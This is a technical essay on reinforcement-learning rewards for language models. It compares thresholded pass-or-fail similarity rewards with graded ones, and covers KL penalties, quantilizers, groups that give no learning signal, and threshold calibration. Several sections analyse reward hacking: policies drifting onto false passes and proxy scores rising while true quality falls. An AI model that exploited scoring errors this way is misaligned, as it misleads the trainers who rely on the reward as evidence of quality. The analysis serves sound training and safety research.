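Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out the solution for a binary reward. Consider the policy that multiplies the starting probability of each text by e^(r/β) and then divides by a constant Z, so that the probabilities add up to 1:

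$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta)$$

The second equation rearranges the objective. Z doesn't depend on the policy being trained. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best possible policy is therefore π_β.

With a thresholded reward, the factor is e^(1/β) for every passing text and 1 for every failing text. The odds of passing rise by exactly this factor:

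$$\frac{p_\beta}{1 - p_\beta} = e^{1/\beta} \cdot \frac{p}{1 - p}$$

Suppose the starting model passes 10 percent of the time and β is 0.2. The odds of passing start at 1 to 9, or 0.111. Multiplying them by e⁵, which is about 148, gives 16.5, so the pass rate rises to 94 percent. The KL divergence from the starting model is 1.96 nats.

All passing texts share the same factor, so their relative probabilities do not change. If the starting model writes one passing answer nine times as often as another, the best policy does too. A graded reward gives every score its own factor. The table compares the two for an invented model that can write only five answers, with τ at 0.85:

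| Output | Score | Starting model | Thresholded, β = 0.2 | Thresholded, β near 0 | Graded, β = 0.2 | Graded, β near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near copy of the reference text | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Close paraphrase | 0.88 | 0.09 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Correct, in other words | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| Vague | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
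| Off topic | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

At β = 0.2, the graded reward barely changes the model because the scores differ by much less than 1. As β approaches 0, the thresholded policy approaches the starting model restricted to its passing texts, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. Each passing text becomes 1/p times as probable as before, which is ten times here. The KL divergence from the starting model is ln(1/p), or 2.3 nats, the smallest possible for a policy whose texts always pass.

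The graded reward keeps moving probability towards the highest-scoring text. In the table, that text starts with a probability of 0.01, so moving all the probability to it produces a KL divergence from the original model of −ln 0.01, or 4.6 nats. For a real model that gives a particular 100-token text a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, the divergence would be 92 nats. With the thresholded reward, there is nothing more to gain once every output passes, and the divergence needed to get there depends only on the original pass rate, not on the probability of the top-scoring text.

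The same β can have very different effects at different thresholds. Dymetman calculates that reaching a pass rate of 0.9 requires a β of 0.23 if the starting model passes 10 percent of the time and 0.45 if it passes half the time. A stricter threshold lowers the starting pass rate. If that rate falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the best pass rate at β = 0.2 falls from 0.94 to 0.60. An experiment that changes τ but keeps β fixed therefore changes both the criterion for passing and the effect of β.

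The penalty restrains the policy less in GRPO, because standardizing the rewards widens the gap between a pass and a fail from 1 to 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the pass rate. This gap is at least 2 and changes as the pass rate changes during training. Mroueh shows that the pass rate after each round is determined by the pass rate before it, and that under mild conditions it settles above its starting value. With a starting pass rate of 0.1 and β = 1, it settles at about 0.45, compared with 0.23 for the unstandardized reward. Passing texts still keep their probabilities relative to one another. Mroueh's analysis leaves out clipping and assumes that each round finds the best policy.

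### The case that a threshold limits reward hacking

A similarity score is a measurable proxy for the quality people want. Optimizing hard against a proxy tends to find outputs that score high but lack that quality. A thresholded reward might avoid the worst of these cases, because raising the score beyond τ does not increase the reward.

The idea is older than its use with language models. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes Jessica Taylor's "quantilizer", an agent that picks at random from, say, the top 10 percent of actions in some trusted distribution instead of taking the action with the highest expected score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the same reason for choosing a good-enough action at random, which is that truly extreme options stay improbable.

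The filtered model is a quantilizer. If the starting model passes 10 percent of the time, the filtered model picks at random from the top-scoring 10 percent of what the starting model would write. Taylor's guarantee follows in one line. Let c(y) be the harm that a text does, with c never negative. The filtered model multiplies no probability by more than 1/p, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{filtered}}[c] = \frac{1}{p} \sum_{y \text{ passes}} \pi_0(y)\, c(y) \;\le\; \frac{1}{p}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c]$$

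With p = 0.1, expected harm can rise at most tenfold. A bizarre text that the starting model writes once in a million attempts will appear at most once in 100,000. Under a graded reward with a weak penalty, the model could end up writing only that text if it had the highest score.

As an argument about training with a thresholded similarity score, this needs four premises:

1. The texts that exploit the score's errors have the very highest scores and are rare in the starting model.
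2. Most of the starting model's passing texts are good.
3. Training ends up near the filtered model.
4. The KL penalty is strong enough to prevent the policy from drifting among passing texts.

The reference text itself normally gets the highest similarity score, and it is usually a good answer. Greedy matching allows some exceptions, such as a text that repeats the reference, but a score close to 1 mostly means a near copy. Texts with the wrong dates, doses and negations that BERTScore tends to miss can score well below the maximum and still pass. A threshold low enough to accept texts that aren't near copies may therefore let in more errors than a stricter one. The argument that exploits lie at the highest scores fits a learned reward model better, because its highest-scoring text can be one that no person would write.

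False passes make up the same share of the filtered model's texts as of the starting model's passing texts. Suppose half of the starting model's answers are good, but only 10 percent of its answers pass, with 4 percent good and 6 percent bad. The rest of its good answers are false fails. Filtering then raises the pass rate from 10 to 100 percent but lowers the share of good answers from 50 to 40 percent. Taylor's bound does not limit the harm rate here, because ten times the starting rate of 50 percent is more than 100 percent.

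*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) reaches a similar result for an agent that picks at random among states with a high observed reward. The guarantee on its true reward weakens as the share of states with a falsely high reward grows. MIRI also warns that quantilizers depend strongly on the distribution they start from.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates how the effect of optimizing a faulty proxy depends on which outputs the proxy overrates. Its example has five possible outputs and two graded proxies, each of which overrates some output by 0.9. Average true quality starts at 0.31. Optimizing the proxy that overrated rare, poor outputs first raised true quality to 0.67 and then lowered it to 0.40. True quality fell from the start when the proxy overrated an output that was already common. Even a restricted form of optimization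 ended with a proxy score of 0.87 and a true quality of 0.04.

A threshold would help against flawed outputs that pass it only if the model rarely produces them, since they would then stay rare relative to better passing texts. Language models often write fluent answers with one wrong detail, so the case where a threshold doesn't help seems more relevant for similarity scores.

The filtered model is the best policy in theory, but gradient steps do not necessarily lead to it. For example, suppose a policy has one adjustable number for each text, and two passing texts have probabilities of 0.09 and 0.01. Without a KL penalty, a policy-gradient step raises a passing text's number in proportion to its current probability. The more common text gets nine times the increase, so its lead grows with every step. If that text is a false pass, training converges on it.

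Dymetman shows a related problem in an example small enough to calculate exactly. The policy generates three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence passes if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 sequences pass, and the starting pass rate is about 0.35. The policy chooses each token based only on the previous one, so it can't represent the filtered model. At β = 0.2, training put 97 percent of the probability on the three sequences that repeat a single token, whereas the filtered model would give about 49 percent to the other six passing sequences. At β = 0.1, training put 97 percent on just one sequence.

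Real language models condition on all the preceding tokens, so this restriction is artificial. But when Dymetman removed it, training with a small β still collapsed, because the steep early gain in pass rate moved the policy towards a single sequence. Starting training from a solution for a moderate β greatly reduced the problem. Dymetman predicts qualitatively that larger models will show the same collapse, but gives no formal guarantee.

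Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (*Whatever Remains Must Be True*, 2025) attribute the loss of variety in models trained to reason to the same tendency. They train directly towards the filtered model, using divergence measures that penalize a policy for abandoning correct answers. On a benchmark of computer-checked proofs, their method covered more problems than earlier methods at comparable precision. The filtered model is therefore a practical target, but ordinary GRPO does not train towards it in this way.

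The weight of the KL penalty, β, defaults to 0 in Hugging Face's GRPO implementation. At that setting, every policy that always passes the threshold is equally good under the objective, including one that always writes the same false pass. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to the expected-reward objective itself, and argues that a KL penalty only opposes the pressure toward collapse and needs careful tuning. Mroueh cites earlier work in which models hacked even simple rule-based rewards when the penalty was weak.

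A threshold τ removes the incentive to raise a similarity score beyond τ, but it doesn't determine which passing texts the model learns to produce. That choice matters more than the last few hundredths of the score.

### Optimizing every threshold at once

Ramasubramanian and colleagues keep the idea of passing a threshold but avoid choosing one. Their method, TailRL, maximizes the average logarithm of the pass rate over all thresholds:

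$$J_{\text{TailRL}} = \int_0^1 \ln p(\tau)\, d\tau$$

TailRL maximizes the integral of log p(τ) over thresholds τ, where p(τ) is the probability that an output scores at least τ. Without the logarithm, this integral is the expected score. The logarithm weights each threshold's gradient by 1/p(τ), so thresholds that the model rarely reaches count for more. If the reward is already binary, all thresholds are equivalent and TailRL becomes MaxRL.

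The trainer samples a group of outputs and, for each threshold, divides one unit of credit equally among the outputs that pass it. Each output collects credit from every threshold below its score. All four answers about leaves share the credit for thresholds from 0 to 0.61, three share it from 0.61 to 0.79, two share the next stretch, and the best answer alone gets the last. Their credits, from best to worst, are 0.278, 0.238, 0.213 and 0.153. After subtracting the average, 0.22, the top two answers both have positive advantages, and the best answer's is 3.3 times the second best's. With the raw scores as rewards, that ratio is 1.7.

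Shifting or stretching all the scores changes the size of this update but not its direction. BERTScore's baseline rescaling would therefore be harmless here.

TailRL's gradient is a weighted sum, over every k, of the gradients of the expected best score among k samples, with weights of 1/k. TailRL therefore favours policies that sometimes produce something excellent. In one experiment, a language model had to rewrite C++ programs to run faster. The reward was the speedup if the new program was correct and 0 otherwise. GRPO and a similar method, RLOO, learned to copy the original program. The best of 1,024 attempts by the TailRL model was on average 7.7 times as fast as the original, compared with 0.98 times for GRPO.

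A program that runs 7.7 times as fast as the original is plainly better than a copy of it, but a higher similarity score doesn't guarantee better text. TailRL pushes harder toward high scores than an ordinary graded reward does, so it would make reward hacking worse where the highest scores come from scoring errors. Ramasubramanian and colleagues did not test it on text similarity.

### What a fixed threshold cost in one experiment

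One experiment directly tested what a model loses when its trainer replaces a graded reward with a thresholded one. The task was to draw a box around an object in a photograph. The score was intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the drawn box and the correct box divided by the total area the two cover. It is 1 for a perfect box and 0 for a box that misses entirely. The model combined a pretrained image network with four outputs, each choosing one of 50 values, so it could draw 6.25 million different boxes.

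One version learned from the continuous IoU with TailRL. Two others learned with MaxRL from a reward of 1 for an IoU above 0.5 or above 0.75, and 0 otherwise. Everything else was the same. Because TailRL turns into MaxRL when the reward is binary, the comparison isolates the effect of the threshold well. The researchers then measured the share of images for which the model's preferred box exceeded three levels of IoU:

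| Training reward | IoU above 0.5 | IoU above 0.75 | IoU above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous IoU | about 0.78 | about 0.63 | about 0.39 |
| Threshold at 0.75 | about 0.78 | about 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Threshold at 0.5 | about 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

Each thresholded model matched the graded one at its own threshold and fell behind at stricter levels. The model trained at 0.5 almost never drew a box that scored above 0.9. Using more samples per image during training did not close the gap, because extra samples can't recover distinctions that thresholding removes from the reward.

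However, a graded reward alone did not ensure good results. In a separate comparison, GRPO and RLOO learned from the continuous IoU but placed fewer boxes above 0.5 IoU than TailRL did, even with 64 times as many samples. The thresholded models matched TailRL at that level, so MaxRL with a threshold apparently beat GRPO with a graded reward there. How a method weights rare successes can matter as much as whether the reward is graded or thresholded.

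The pass-rate identity implies that there is no incentive to score above the threshold, and this applies equally to text. A model trained to reach a BERTScore of 0.85 earns no extra reward for reaching 0.95. The size of the resulting loss may be quite different for text, because a language model already has tendencies before this training that a KL penalty may preserve.

The value of the lost precision is also less certain for text than for bounding boxes. A box with an IoU of 0.9 is more accurate than one with 0.6, but a text that scores 0.95 may be a better answer than one that scores 0.85, or may only use more of the reference text's words. If the score stops tracking quality somewhere above the threshold, ignoring further gains does little harm. Otherwise, the trainer may want a reward that stays graded above the threshold.

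## When too few outputs pass for the model to learn

With GRPO, the model learns nothing from the reward when all the outputs in a group pass or all of them fail. This is a particular risk early in training, when the model may rarely reach the threshold.

### How often a group is silent

Suppose the pass rate for a prompt is p and the model samples G outputs independently. All of them pass with probability p^G, and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The probability of a silent group is therefore

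$$P(\text{silent}) = p^G + (1 - p)^G$$

| Pass rate | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99.6% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 93.8% |
| 0.01 | 96.1% | 92.3% | 85.1% | 52.6% |
| 0.1 | 65.6% | 43.0% | 18.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 65.6% | 43.0% | 18.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.99 | 96.1% | 92.3% | 85.1% | 52.6% |

The lower half of the table mirrors the upper half, so a threshold that is too low stops learning as much as one that is too high. Suppose the similarity scores of one prompt's outputs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.86 and a standard deviation of 0.02. With groups of eight and a threshold τ of 0.86, fewer than 1 percent of groups give no learning signal. That share rises to about 95 percent both at 0.91, where almost no outputs pass, and at 0.81, where almost all do.

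The average pass rate over a dataset can hide the problem. If half of the prompts have a pass rate of 0.01 and the other half 0.99, the average is 0.5, but 92 percent of groups of eight outputs are silent because all eight get the same reward. Trainers therefore need to track the share of silent groups as well.

When only one of eight outputs passes, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331. The passing output gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failing output gets −0.38. If seven pass, each of them gets +0.38 and the single failure gets −2.65. A lone pass in a group of G outputs has an advantage of √(G − 1), which is 7.9 when G is 64. GRPO therefore pushes the model harder towards a passing output when passes are rarer, even if it is a false pass.

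Groups in which every output fails contribute nothing to the update, which offsets much of this emphasis on rare passes. At a pass rate of 0.01, GRPO's weight is ten times that of the plain policy gradient only when groups are very large. With eight outputs per group, most groups have no passes, and the average weight is only 2.6 times that of the plain policy gradient.

Changing the reward for a failure from 0 to −1 doesn't help. If r is the 0-or-1 reward, the new reward is 2r − 1. This doubles both each output's distance from the mean and the standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same. If all eight outputs in a group fail, their advantages are still zero, and the model learns nothing from them.

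### Three experiments with mostly silent groups

In *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to use retrieved notes to answer questions about a user's past conversations. At first they gave a reward of 1 only if the answer exactly matched the stored one, which is the strictest threshold a text-similarity score can have. A single graphics card had room for only four outputs per prompt.

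The reward for the answer stayed at zero for several hundred steps. The model could still earn up to 0.2 for using the required format, so the total reward was not zero and could mislead anyone who watched only that number.

Part of the problem was probably that the reward failed some correct answers. He and colleagues later trained models with a different reward, and one of them answered "Your new Samsung TV is 55 inches" to a question whose stored answer was "55-inch". The language model Claude 3 Haiku, acting as a judge, scored this reply 5 out of 5, but the reply would fail an exact match.

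The researchers then switched to token-level F1, a graded score that combines the share of tokens in the model's answer that appear in the stored answer with the share of tokens in the stored answer that appear in the model's. By step 5, the average reward was 0.23 with a standard deviation of 0.03, enough variation to restore GRPO's training signal. There is little sign, however, that the graded reward produced better answers. The best of three training sets raised F1 only from 0.119 to 0.131 on one benchmark and from 0.141 to 0.155 on another, and the judge's average ratings for that model were slightly lower than for the untrained one, at 3.22 against 3.27 and 3.36 against 3.39.

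He et al. suggest that groups of about 128 outputs, as in earlier work, would have included some exact matches. That may be optimistic for their starting model. If 300 steps with four outputs each produced no pass, the average pass rate was probably below 0.25 percent. Even at 0.25 percent, only about 27 percent of groups of 128 would contain a pass.

Strict rules can also make passes rare when a language model does the grading. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to answer questions about heart disease. A language model checked each answer against a rubric, a list of desirable and undesirable features with points attached. Each of the 1,000 training steps used six outputs for one prompt.

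The researchers also calculated what other reward rules would have given the 6,000 training outputs. Under a pass-or-fail rule that required every desirable feature and no undesirable one, 21 outputs, or 0.35 percent, would have received a reward. Those outputs came from at most 21 of the 1,000 groups, so at least 97.9 percent of the groups would have had no rewarded output and provided no learning signal. The failures included an output with a normalized rubric score of 0.92. Simple partial credit gave a non-zero reward to 62.2 percent of the outputs.

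Ahmadi and colleagues measured how rarely outputs passed the pass-or-fail rule but didn't train a model with it, so their figures can't tell us how such a model would have performed. Their other results show that giving partial credit wasn't enough to ensure a clear improvement. One graded reward, a weighted sum with fixed weights for essential, important and optional features, raised accuracy on 500 test questions from 36.2 to 39.6 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Two other graded rewards reached 49.8 and 50.2 percent, which were statistically indistinguishable. One of them gave up to 15 points for partial credit and 5 more for a complete pass, while the other had no such jump for a complete pass.

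Passes can also be too common. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to rewrite questions into better search queries, with eight rewrites per question. The pass-or-fail reward was 1 if a passage containing the answer appeared among the top search results. They compared it with three other rewards: one that rose in steps, one graded by how many such passages appeared and how high they ranked, and a mixture of this graded reward with a rubric. The rubric's criteria came from experts, who graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. A language model applied the criteria.

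| Training reward | Groups with differing rewards | Answer in top 3 results |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 6.5% | 68.0% |
| Stepped | 17.5% | 68.5% |
| Graded | 41.4% | 71.9% |
| Graded, with rubric | 43.9–44.6% | 73.6–74.0% |

Prompting a language model to rewrite the questions, without reinforcement learning, scored 67.9 percent, so the pass-or-fail reward produced almost no gain. Searching with the original question scored 71.9 percent, so the graded reward only matched the result of not rewriting. Adding the rubric gave a real but modest improvement, and two language models not used in training also rated the final answers slightly higher.

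The paper attributes the failure of the pass-or-fail reward to sparsity, but Bansal and colleagues report that all eight rewrites failed in only 18.3 percent of groups. If the 6.5 percent of groups with mixed results comes from the same kind of groups, then every rewrite passed in about three quarters of them, and the usual problem was that the test was too easy. This is plausible because the original question already retrieved the answer in the top ten results 83 percent of the time.

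Even with the graded reward, more than half of the groups gave no learning signal, perhaps because different rewrites often retrieved the same passages. BERTScore would rarely give different texts exactly the same score, so using it as a graded reward should almost always leave some variation within a group.

### Larger groups and replacement groups

The most direct remedy is to sample more outputs per prompt. For at least half of the groups to contain a pass, the group size G must be about 0.69/p, where p is the pass rate. That is 69 outputs at a pass rate of 0.01 and 693 at 0.001. The compute needed to generate and score outputs grows in proportion to G.

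Larger groups do not find passes more efficiently. At a pass rate of 0.01, 64 outputs contain 0.64 passes on average, however the trainer divides them. One group of 64 has a 47 percent chance of being useful, while eight groups of eight, each for a different prompt, yield 0.62 useful groups on average. A larger group mainly raises the chance that a particular prompt gives a signal, and it allows a more accurate estimate of that prompt's pass rate.

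Another remedy is to discard silent groups and sample others until the batch is full. Bansal and colleagues cite DAPO, a variant of GRPO that does this. The number of outputs needed can be calculated from the table of silent groups. With eight outputs per group, filling one place in the batch takes an average of 8.1 outputs at a pass rate of 0.5, 14 at 0.1 and about 104 at 0.01. The batch also shifts towards prompts of medium difficulty, so the hardest prompts get the least training per output sampled.

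Trainers can instead remove unhelpful prompts beforehand. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (*REVEALER*, 2025) trained a model to judge whether each element of a text prompt appears correctly in a generated image. Before reinforcement learning, they removed the examples that the model already judged entirely correctly, which left about 20,000 of 25,000. Accuracy was 85.3 percent with this step and 82.0 percent without it on one benchmark, and 86.1 and 84.1 percent on another. Their reward was graded, so the experiment doesn't measure the benefit for a thresholded reward, where easy prompts would do more damage. The filter also goes out of date as the model improves.

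Dropping silent groups without replacing them can do harm. When Kaddour (2026), in *Target Policy Optimization*, tried this with GRPO on a small model, the final error rate rose from 6.3 to 29.7 percent. Training made four passes over each batch. Kaddour's explanation is that after the useful groups had changed the model, the silent groups helped pull it back towards its state when it wrote the outputs. This effect should not occur with only one update per batch.

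### Getting more from each pass

The main proposal in *Target Policy Optimization* (TPO) is a different update for the few groups that do contain a pass. GRPO pushes each output's probability up or down according to its advantage, but sets no point at which the push should stop. TPO first calculates what the probabilities should become and then trains the model towards them. Let p_i be the old probability of output i relative to the others in its group, and u_i its standardized reward, which is the same number as GRPO's advantage. The target is

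$$q_i = \frac{p_i\, e^{u_i}}{\sum_j p_j\, e^{u_j}}$$

Suppose eight outputs start out equally likely and one passes. The passing output has u = 2.65 and the others have u = −0.38, so its target probability is e^3.02, or about 20.6, times that of each other output. This makes its target 20.6/27.6, or 75 percent, up from 12.5 percent. Once the model reaches this target, the gradient is zero. In a silent group every u_i is zero, so the target equals the old probabilities and the first update from that group has no effect.

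Kaddour tested this with a reward of 1 for an exactly correct sequence and 0 otherwise, given only at the end. A small transformer had to reverse sequences of 7 to 10 tokens from a vocabulary of two. A random guess at a 10-token sequence is right once in 1,024 attempts, so about 99.2 percent of groups of eight are silent at the start. With 100 prompts per step, the model initially sees less than one useful group per step. These are the percentages of sequences with any mistake after training:

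| Method | 7 tokens | 8 tokens | 9 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPO | 6.9 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 7.4 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 14.5 | 27.6 | 30.0 | 50.4 |
| GRPO without KL penalty | 66.6 | 92.5 | over 95 | over 95 |

The KL penalty made a large difference to GRPO. It kept the model close to the version that had generated the current batch, whereas the usual penalty keeps it close to the starting model. The result still suggests that combining a rare reward with several updates per batch and no penalty is risky.

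On 8-token sequences, raising the group size from 4 to 64 outputs per prompt cut TPO's error from 8.9 to 0.36 percent. GRPO's error fell from 19.4 percent with 4 outputs to 4.4 percent with 32, then rose to 5.6 percent with 64. Because larger groups used more outputs in total, up to 16 times as many, the comparison doesn't show which size works best for a fixed total number of outputs.

TPO's advantage partly held for language models with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, trained with 16 outputs per prompt. On school mathematics problems, TPO learned faster than GRPO at first, but both ended with about 85 to 87 percent correct. On a graph-colouring puzzle, one model stayed near zero for 300 steps with GRPO but reached about 0.96 with TPO.

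Models can learn from rare rewards more easily in these tasks than in most writing. Every sequence in the reversal task follows the same rule, so one lucky success helps with all the others, whereas a summary that passes for one news article may help little with the next. TPO also needs at least one passing output, and it would move the model just as strongly towards a bad output that passes as towards a good one.

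### Raising the pass rate before training

If the starting model almost never passes, a trainer can first teach it with ordinary next-word training on example answers. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, measured how much this supervised warm-up matters. They used a task with one correct output, a film quotation about life and a box of chocolates. The reward was 1 if the output contained the quotation, with a penalty for length, and 0 otherwise. For the warm-up, 20 percent of the examples were the target and the rest were other quotations. The table shows how often four Qwen language models produced the target before and after reinforcement learning:

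| Model | Before, no warm-up | After, no warm-up | Before, with warm-up | After, with warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100.0% |

Without warm-up, the outcome depended heavily on the starting pass rate. The only model that began above 1 percent succeeded, after about 40 steps with no visible progress. The largest model failed because it never produced the quotation. After warm-up, all four models learned the task.

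However, the starting pass rate does not fully predict how much a model will learn. In a second experiment, Clay and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on a single problem from the AIME mathematics competition. At the start, 3.9 percent of the model's answers were correct, slightly more than for the successful model in the table, but training with a pass-or-fail reward raised this only to 10.2 percent.

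Warm-up needs example answers, which can be expensive. A similarity reward already requires reference texts, so the trainer can reuse them for warm-up. But the model may learn their wording along with their content. This would raise the pass rate even if the answers got no better, and could make correct answers with different wording even rarer.

Lowering the threshold also raises the pass rate, at the price of more false passes.

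### Partial credit, and when pass or fail works better

The remaining remedy is to reward near misses. Clay and colleagues replaced the pass-or-fail reward for the film quotation with one based on edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. The model still received its reward once, at the end, but an output with half of the quotation received a higher reward than an unrelated one. Without warm-up, the share of Qwen3-1.7B's outputs that matched the quotation exactly rose from 0.5 percent to nearly 50 percent, compared with 10 percent under the pass-or-fail reward.

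After warm-up, the order reversed. The model trained on pass-or-fail rewards reached 98.7 percent exact matches, more than the model trained on edit distance. The researchers suggest that edit distance gave too little extra reward for an exact match over a near match.

On the mathematics problem, partial credit for five intermediate results, checked by a language model, raised accuracy from 3.9 to 92.2 percent. After warm-up, accuracy was about the same with partial credit (86.7 percent) as without it (85.9 percent). A version of the model that the researchers had trained to avoid the correct answer stayed at zero accuracy with either reward. It learned some of the intermediate steps, and its average partial-credit reward rose to about 0.6, so a rising graded reward does not guarantee that any output will pass.

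In another controlled comparison, Ma, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Eval-R1*, trained two versions of a model to rate, from 0 to 10, how well a generated image fits its text prompt. One version earned a reward only for a correct rating. The other earned a graded reward, so that if people had given an image 7, a rating of 8 earned more than a rating of 3. The graded version's ratings had a rank correlation of about 0.58 with human ratings, compared with 0.47 for the pass-or-fail version. On a second benchmark, the figures were 0.69 and 0.61.

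When Ma and colleagues trained a model to choose the better of two images, the gap between graded and pass-or-fail rewards nearly vanished. The model agreed with people in 66.1 percent of cases when trained with the graded reward and 65.2 percent with the pass-or-fail reward. The researchers suggest this is because the choice has only three possible answers, including a tie, which leaves few near misses to reward.

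*REVEALER* also uses a graded reward, equal to 1 minus the average squared error of its scores. An error of 0.4 therefore lowers the reward four times as much as an error of 0.2. Its main ablations test other parts of the method and keep the reward graded, so its high accuracy is not evidence that a graded reward works better than a pass-or-fail one.

In these comparisons, graded rewards helped most when the model rarely passed at the start or when a close answer had value in itself, as with image ratings. Pass-or-fail rewards did as well or better when the model already passed fairly often and only an exact answer counted. The bounding-box experiment fits this pattern, since thresholding the reward did not worsen results measured at that threshold. Only the film quotation involved similarity to a reference text, and it had a single correct wording, unlike a summary or an explanation.

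For open-ended text, an output that scores just below the threshold may be a good answer in different words, which is a reason to give partial credit. But small differences in the score may also mean nothing, and GRPO magnifies them. If seven outputs score 0.860 and one scores 0.861, the advantages are −0.38 and +2.65, the same as if one output had passed and seven had failed. Kaddour notes that TPO has the same weakness because it also standardizes rewards. A threshold ignores such differences unless the scores fall on opposite sides of it.

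## How the threshold is chosen

The threshold should let the policy's outputs pass often enough for it to learn, but not so often that whole groups of outputs pass. It should also pass only good texts. The trainer can quickly check the pass rate by sampling some outputs and counting the passes, but someone has to read the outputs to decide which ones are good. A threshold that meets one of these aims can fail the other, especially when the starting model seldom writes good texts.

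### How many rewards go to good texts

Suppose people label a sample of outputs, and at a certain threshold 90 percent of the good texts pass but only 10 percent of the bad ones. If half of 1,000 outputs are good, 450 good texts and 50 bad texts pass, so 90 percent of the rewards go to good texts. If only 5 percent are good, 45 good texts and 95 bad ones pass, and the figure drops to 32 percent. Write g for the share of outputs that are good, a for the share of good texts that pass, and b for the share of bad texts that pass:

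$$\text{share of rewards that go to good texts} = \frac{a\,g}{a\,g + b\,(1-g)}$$

When only 32 percent of passing texts are good, a pass is still informative, because good texts are six times as common among passing texts as among all outputs. But if training ends near the filtered model (the starting model restricted to its passing texts), about two thirds of the trained model's outputs will be bad.

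When 5 percent of outputs are good, the trainer would have to cut b, the share of bad texts that pass, to about 0.5 percent for 90 percent of passing texts to be good again. This assumes that no more good texts fail than before. To be 95 percent confident that b is that low, the trainer would need a labelled sample with about 570 bad texts, even if all of them fail.

Raising the threshold lowers b, but it lowers a as well. As an illustration, suppose 5 percent of outputs are good, the scores of good texts follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.88, and those of bad texts follow one with a mean of 0.82. Both have a standard deviation of 0.03. The last column gives the share of groups of eight in which all outputs pass or all fail, so that GRPO learns nothing:

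| Threshold | Good texts that pass | Bad texts that pass | Rewards that go to good texts | Silent groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | 98% | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 0.85 | 84% | 16% | 22% | 18% |
| 0.88 | 50% | 2% | 54% | 68% |
| 0.91 | 16% | 0.1% | 86% | 93% |

No threshold in the table does well on both measures. But if half of the starting model's outputs were good, a threshold of 0.85 would give 84 percent of rewards to good texts and leave under 1 percent of groups without a learning signal. Improving the starting model can therefore help more than adjusting the threshold.

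Errors in the reward would be less harmful if they struck at random. Suppose every good text passed with probability a and every bad text with probability b, whatever else the text contained. The expected reward would then be

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = a\,g + b\,(1-g) = b + (a-b)\,g$$

The policy could raise this reward only by writing good texts more often. The errors would weaken the training signal by a factor of a − b but would not change its direction.

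A similarity score does not err at random. It gives the same text the same result every time, so the policy can learn which kinds of bad text pass, and b rises during training. The next table keeps a at 90 percent:

| Bad texts that pass | Rewards to good texts, half of outputs good | Rewards to good texts, 5% of outputs good |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 32% |
| 30% | 75% | 14% |
| 50% | 64% | 9% |

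The pass rate in the last column rises from 14 percent in the first row to 33 percent in the second, but the model writes no more good texts than before. On a training chart, this rise looks like progress. A trainer who calibrates the threshold on the starting model's outputs therefore needs to label a new sample later in training.

### Calibration on human labels

The most direct way to calibrate a threshold is to choose the value whose passes and fails agree best with people's labels. Evidence on how well this works comes from research on detecting hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements by language models. To test a detector, researchers need to know which answers are correct, and many count an answer as correct if its similarity to a stored answer reaches a threshold. This is the same rule as a thresholded reward, but here it isn't used for training.

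The thresholds vary widely. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) lists the values used in earlier studies. Several used 0.5 for ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Others tried values from 0.1 to 1. One study used 0.9 for the cosine between sentence embeddings.

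Santilli and colleagues tested which rules agree with human judgment, using 450 answers to factual questions from a seven-billion-parameter model that had to reply in one brief sentence. Four people judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference answer. For ROUGE-L and embedding cosine, agreement with these judgments depended heavily on the threshold, and a poorly chosen threshold gave nearly every answer the same label. The best threshold also varied with the set of questions and with how wordy the answers were.

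For BERTScore, a threshold of 0.8 agreed best with the human labels. The researchers chose it using the same answers on which they measured agreement, so agreement would probably be somewhat lower on new answers. The threshold is also specific to their encoder, their score scale, and short factual answers.

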